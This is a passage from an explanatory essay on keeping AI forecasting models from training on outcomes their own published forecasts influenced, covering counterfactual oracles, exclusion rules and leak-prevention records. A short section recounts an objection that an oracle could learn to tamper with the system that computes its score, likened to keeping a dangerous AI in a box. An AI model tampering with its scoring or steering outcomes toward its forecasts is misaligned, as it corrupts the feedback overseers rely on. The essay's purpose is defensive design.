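|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
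| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Each version closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit. In Hardt's general formula, if the outcome is α times the baseline plus β times the forecast, and β is between −1 and 1, retraining settles at α/(1 − β) times the baseline. Here that is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so every company's forecast ends up 75% above the profit it would have earned without a forecast.

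The companies stay in the right order only because forecasts affect them all equally. Suppose another company would earn 8 and nobody reacts to forecasts about it. Its forecast stays at 8, while the forecast for the company that would have earned 6 climbs to 10.5, wrongly ranking that company higher.

In theory, a penalty on large forecasts can reverse the inflation. If training adds δ times the squared forecast to the squared error, Hardt's formula becomes α/(1 + δ − β), and a δ of 0.3 brings the first company's forecast back to exactly 6. But the operator would need to know α and β to choose 0.3, whereas leaving out the published profits requires knowing neither. The same penalty would also lower the unaffected company's forecast from 8 to about 6.2.

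### Training on a random selection of questions

An operator could build most of this with ordinary machine learning. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) restated the design as a system that keeps learning while in use, from a random selection of the questions it answers. An erasure event means that a question has been selected for training. The label must come from a process that the answer can't influence, so the answer stays in protected storage until the score is computed. Until then, people may look at the question, for example to find out what happened, but not at the answer.

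Dai credits the random selection to Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which is about training systems on human judgements. Christiano recommends drawing the training cases from those the system is actually handling, after it has responded to them. If the system can't predict which cases will be drawn, there can't be any noticeable difference between those cases and the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases implies good behaviour on the others. Christiano expects that most projects could use a less demanding method.

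This guarantee covers what the forecaster sees when it answers, but not what happens afterwards. Publication changes the outcome, which is why the oracle's error on published questions never reached zero. Repeated forecasts weaken the guarantee even for what the forecaster sees, because a model that searches the web will rarely find articles quoting its own earlier forecast of a withheld question, so it gets little practice at reading them in training.

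Leaving published questions out of training is safer than recording a reward of zero for them, which is what the original design does. FutureWorld's reward is the negative Brier score, so a perfect forecast earns zero. Recording zero would do no harm in FutureWorld, which compares several attempts at the same question, because every attempt would get the same reward. But a training method that compared rewards across questions would treat every published forecast as perfect.

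### Objections to the design

In the comments under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical system, which the oracle's output could affect. He argued that just making that system hard to tamper with runs into the same problems as trying to keep a dangerous AI in a box. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if a simple program compares a stored answer with an independent label than if someone produces the label after reading the answer.

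Another participant answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't push a model towards tampering. Dai then pointed out that a model trying to match the label and a model trying to get a good computed score would be indistinguishable in training unless tampering occurred. Dai later added a note to the post about a change of mind on its claim that tampering can't happen. Whether clean labels would stop a model from learning to prefer influence is a separate, unsettled question. For a present-day service, the more likely failure is that the employee who looks up the outcome has already seen the withheld forecast.

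Another comment concerned several groups that each run a counterfactual oracle. Unless the groups share the same random draw, the others will have publicly answered most of the questions that one group erases. Dai agreed only vaguely and asked for an example, and the commenter suggested rival stock market forecasters.

The company formula shows how serious this could be. Suppose two services each withhold 10% of their forecasts, with separate draws, and each trains only on outcomes whose forecasts it withheld. When one withholds its forecast, the other still publishes 90% of the time. Their forecasts then settle where

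f = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6f),

which gives about 9.5. A single service that trained on all its outcomes, published and withheld, would get the same result. Although both services followed the rule, it removed less than a quarter of the inflation from 6 to 10.5. With a shared draw, both would have learned the correct 6.

A company can easily share a draw among all versions of its own model. Competitors would have to agree on the draw, on which questions count as the same, and on staying silent together. Such an agreement seems unlikely without outside pressure.

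The newest objection, from Heitzig (2026) in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads the forecast, which anyone reading it knows is false. An investor who reads a forecast of 6 will see a profit of 7.8, whereas the retrained forecast of 10.5 comes true.

However, more than one possible forecast may come true if published. In Heitzig's example, a start-up has a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. An oracle that picks between them is making a decision about the founder's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the set ranges from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would reach. For the company in the example, it would run from 6 to 10.5.

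This is a good argument about what to publish, but exposure records and withheld outcomes are still just as useful. Heitzig's method assumes the operator already has an estimate of what would happen after each possible answer. An operator would need withheld outcomes to estimate the lower end of the range, and published outcomes, stored with their forecasts, to estimate how people react. If the training set doesn't mark which outcomes are which, it can't support either estimate.

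### What developers of forecasting models record

Developers who train language models to forecast already keep detailed records, mainly to stop the answers from leaking into the questions. They usually train on events that are already over because, as *OpenForecaster* explains, waiting weeks for each answer is too slow. Three well-documented projects are *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the later *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues), and *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a benchmark from November.

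| | Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning | Future-as-Label | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Question opened, closed and settled; forecast date | Forecast date; publication time of each article; earliest dated source for the outcome | Time of each search |
| Sources | News headlines given to the model | News articles given to the model; separate sources for the outcome | Every search result, with its source and query |
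| Protection against leaks | Headlines from before the forecast date; another model checks the test questions | Excludes articles without a clear date | Searches while the question is still open |
| Who saw a forecast | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The researchers on the 2025 project collected 10,000 training questions from Polymarket and picked a random forecast date for each. For their 1,265 test questions, they also asked OpenAI's o3 to flag news that shouldn't have been available on the forecast date, and dropped the affected questions. They excluded test questions that nobody had traded on, so that they could compare the model with the market. This meant every test question had public odds backed by money. The researchers recorded the odds at the time of each test forecast. These odds are useful evidence of what forecasts were in circulation, but the researchers had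 no record of who had seen them.

*Future-as-Label* dates each outcome by the earliest source that supports it. An exposure log could date events in the same way.

ForecastGym shows how badly date filters can fail. Every two days, its developers sent queries about 150 open questions to four commercial search services and saved the results. After 60 of the questions had settled, they repeated some of the searches with the services' date filters on. With one service, the filtered results practically revealed the answer to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with those results, versus 0.224 with results saved while the questions were open. Only 37% of the saved documents had a publication date, and about 7% of those dates were later than the day of the search.

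ForecastGym hides any saved results that show the question's own market price before giving the rest to a model, so that the model can't copy the price. This removes 6.5% of all results. Han and colleagues leave prediction markets in FutureWorld's search results. They say other forecasting systems usually do the same, and they call the effect on the model an open problem.

None of these projects needed to record who saw its model's forecasts, because the forecasts were made after the events. It is less clear whether a company that already has a forecaster in use can do without such a record. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training a model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic's earlier system had been competing in the Metaculus Cup since summer 2025, so the last months of training data come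 from a time when the company was already forecasting.

A tournament entry is very unlikely to have changed many of those outcomes, but checking would require a record of who had read the earlier system's forecasts. Mantic stores the research it gives the model for each question, but doesn't mention in its account whether it records who saw the forecasts.

### Why date filters don't stop influence

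A date filter controls the model's inputs, while influence reaches the label through the world:

- News from after the forecast date → model's input. The filter blocks this path.
- Published forecast → readers → event → label. The filter has no effect on this path.

For the ferry forecast of 3 March, an operator could use the log to give the next model only web pages saved before 06:40 that morning, so none would reveal that the line closed on 18 May. But if passengers cancelled because of the forecast, the forecast would still have influenced the label "closed". ForecastGym's method of saving results while a question is open wouldn't remove that influence either, because it also protects only the inputs.

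Date filters can even remove evidence that a forecast influenced the outcome. An article from April reporting that bookings fell after the forecast would help the operator decide whether to exclude the question, but the filter would remove it as too late. The operator should keep later articles in a separate file for checking exposure. A language model could search them for mentions of the forecast, much as o3 searched for leaks, but it shouldn't be the same model that settles the question.

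The filter also lets earlier forecasts through. If version 3 trains on a ferry question dated 10 March, its inputs may include an article from 4 March quoting version 2's forecast. Removing such articles stops version 3 from copying version 2's forecasts. But an operator who removes them should also exclude from training any outcomes those forecasts may have influenced, or version 3 will attribute the forecast's effect to the ferry line's bookings or debts.

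### Four rules and three questions

The strictest rule lets nothing that follows from a model's use affect later training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose this for an AI system designed to predict without pursuing goals. The system would train on a fixed set of statements, most labelled with their source and date. Its published answers could not feed back into training, and their consequences could not affect which model the developers chose next.

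The restriction on choosing models is worth copying. If a service excludes exposed outcomes from training but then releases the candidate with the best public record, it is still selecting on outcomes that its forecasts may have influenced. The ban on later data is harder to copy, because a forecaster of world events would soon be out of date without newer data. A fixed data set may also contain outcomes that an earlier system influenced, and a source and date wouldn't reveal that influence.

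A service that wants to keep retraining needs a rule for deciding which recent outcomes to use. Three questions show how the main options differ:

- **Published:** Will the ferry line end all scheduled sailings by 30 June? Version 2's forecast went to 412 subscribers on 3 March.
- **Reworded:** Will the ferry line still be running scheduled sailings on 1 July? Version 3 answered this in an internal test, and nobody else saw the answer.
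- **Related:** Will a rival ferry line add a daily sailing by 30 June? Nobody outside the service saw this forecast either. But passengers who left the first line may have booked with the rival, which then needed another sailing.

The table shows what happens if the operator looks up each question separately in the log. The results for the last rule are for an example in which each question had its own draw, with an 80% chance of publication, and the draws withheld the second and third forecasts.

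| Rule | Published | Reworded | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude if any version answered publicly before settlement | Excluded | Kept | Kept |
| Exclude if more than 1,000 people saw the forecast | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Exclude only what happened after first publication | Kept up to 3 March | Kept in full | Kept in full |
| Withhold at random and reweight | Excluded | Kept, counted five times | Kept, counted five times |

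Every rule keeps two questions in the retraining data that it should exclude: the reworded question, whose label describes the same closure as the published question's label, and the question about the rival, which the forecast may have influenced less directly. Reweighting makes both mistakes worse, as it does with leaks. If the two questions are drawn separately, there is an 80% chance that the service published the original forecast even though it withheld the reworded one.

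**Excluding anything answered publicly by any version** is the simplest rule to audit, but as usually worded it can favour events that happened, because a question that settles early has less time to be published. Suppose that 40 of 100 ferry lines close, at an even pace over four months, and that forecasts have no influence. The service picks 50 lines at random and plans to publish their forecasts on random days in the same period. About 10 of those lines close before their publication day, so the service never publishes their forecasts and the lines stay in the retraining data. The other 50 lines add 20 closures and 30 survivals, which makes 30 closures in 60 cases. The apparent closure rate is therefore 50%, although the true rate is 40%.

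To avoid this, the operator should exclude every question whose forecast it planned to publish before the deadline, whether or not it managed to do so. In the example, this leaves 20 closures among 50 lines, the correct 40%.

**A limit on audience size** keeps many more labels. It is reasonable only if an experiment has shown that small audiences rarely affect outcomes, since a few creditors may have more influence than hundreds of newsletter readers. The operator must also add up the audience across wordings and versions of a question. Otherwise, three versions with 400 readers each would all pass a limit of 1,000.

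**Excluding only what happened after first publication** saves part of the data if the operator shortens the question to end on that date. The outcome has to come before publication, but when a service forecasts the same question repeatedly, it is easy to check the forecast's date instead. Suppose version 2 made a private forecast about the ferry line on 20 February, before the public one on 3 March. The February forecast predates publication, but its label is whether the line closed by the end of June, which the March forecast may have influenced.

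**Random withholding with weights** is the only one of the four rules that can recover the original mix of questions, and only if there is overlap. Linked questions must share a single draw, which reduces precision because their outcomes tend to be alike. If 1,000 questions form groups of 20 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 345 unrelated questions.

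For most services, the first rule looks like the best default, as long as the operator also applies it to groups of linked questions and to planned publication. Random withholding is better where a service can accept leaving some questions unanswered. An audience limit should be set only after measurement, and the cut-off at first publication is most useful for questions that stay private for a long time.

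### Finding reworded and related questions

Two questions are effectively the same if the answer to one settles the other, even when their labels are opposite. Partly overlapping questions also count as the same, because a ferry line that closes by the end of May has also closed by the end of June. An operator could store the organisation, the event and the dates for each question, and compare those instead of the wording. ForecastGym avoids duplicates by selecting at most one question for each real-world event.

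FutureWorld automatically sorts questions into subject areas by keyword, converts their text into numbers that represent its meaning, groups questions whose numbers are close, and keeps one from each group. This is designed to give the model varied questions to train on, and it would be a poor way to detect influence. Questions about the temperature in Dallas on two different days would look almost identical to the program, although no forecast affects either temperature. A forecast about a ferry line could affect the bank that lends to it, but the program might put questions about the two in separate subject areas and never compare them.

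For related questions, the operator could list in advance who would gain or lose if the event happened, perhaps with a language model's help. The list needs a limit, because including everyone a closure could affect would soon bring in the whole local economy. The operator can find that limit by withholding some forecasts at random. If rival lines add sailings in 30% of cases after a published closure forecast and in 20% after a withheld one, rivals belong on the list. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 cases of each kind, so the operator can test broad types of link, such as direct competitors, but not individual pairs of firms.

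Linked forecasts also cause trouble when one serves as the label for another. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes this for questions that take months to settle. Each month the model predicts what it will forecast the next month about an election, and only the last forecast, in October, is scored against the result. Arun warns that a public forecast could affect the vote. If the service publishes the October forecast and therefore excludes the election result, the earlier forecasts have only other forecasts as labels. The model could then make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with each other, so the operator should exclude the whole chain.

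### The cost of exclusion

The questions with the most readers lose their labels first. Suppose a service forecasts 1,000 questions and excludes every one it answers publicly:

| Questions | Number | Share published | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by journalists | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Requested by clients | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Others | 600 | 10% | 540 |

The service keeps 60% of its labels overall, but none for the questions that journalists follow and only a fifth for those its clients requested. Excluding linked questions too would remove more labels, probably again on the subjects people care about most. The service also loses more labels if better forecasts attract more clients. If it then publishes 95% of the forecasts in the middle row, 15 labels remain there instead of 60.

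There is some evidence that a model can forecast prominent questions well without training on them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model only on automatically generated questions, then tested it on 293 human-written Metaculus questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, a larger gain than on new generated questions. They suggest that Metaculus questions may concern better-known events that have more information available. Mantic also trained on generated questions and improved its model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, where 100 is perfect.

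These results are encouraging, but neither project compared its model with one also trained on prominent questions. Their generated questions weren't especially obscure, since *Future-as-Label* based its questions on international and financial news.

The service can recover some of these labels by randomly withholding forecasts or by privately forecasting events that will settle before the next scheduled publication. Neither method helps much with a national election if the service always publishes its forecast months ahead. For such questions, the cleanest labels come from elections held before anyone read the service's forecasts, and those labels become less relevant every year.
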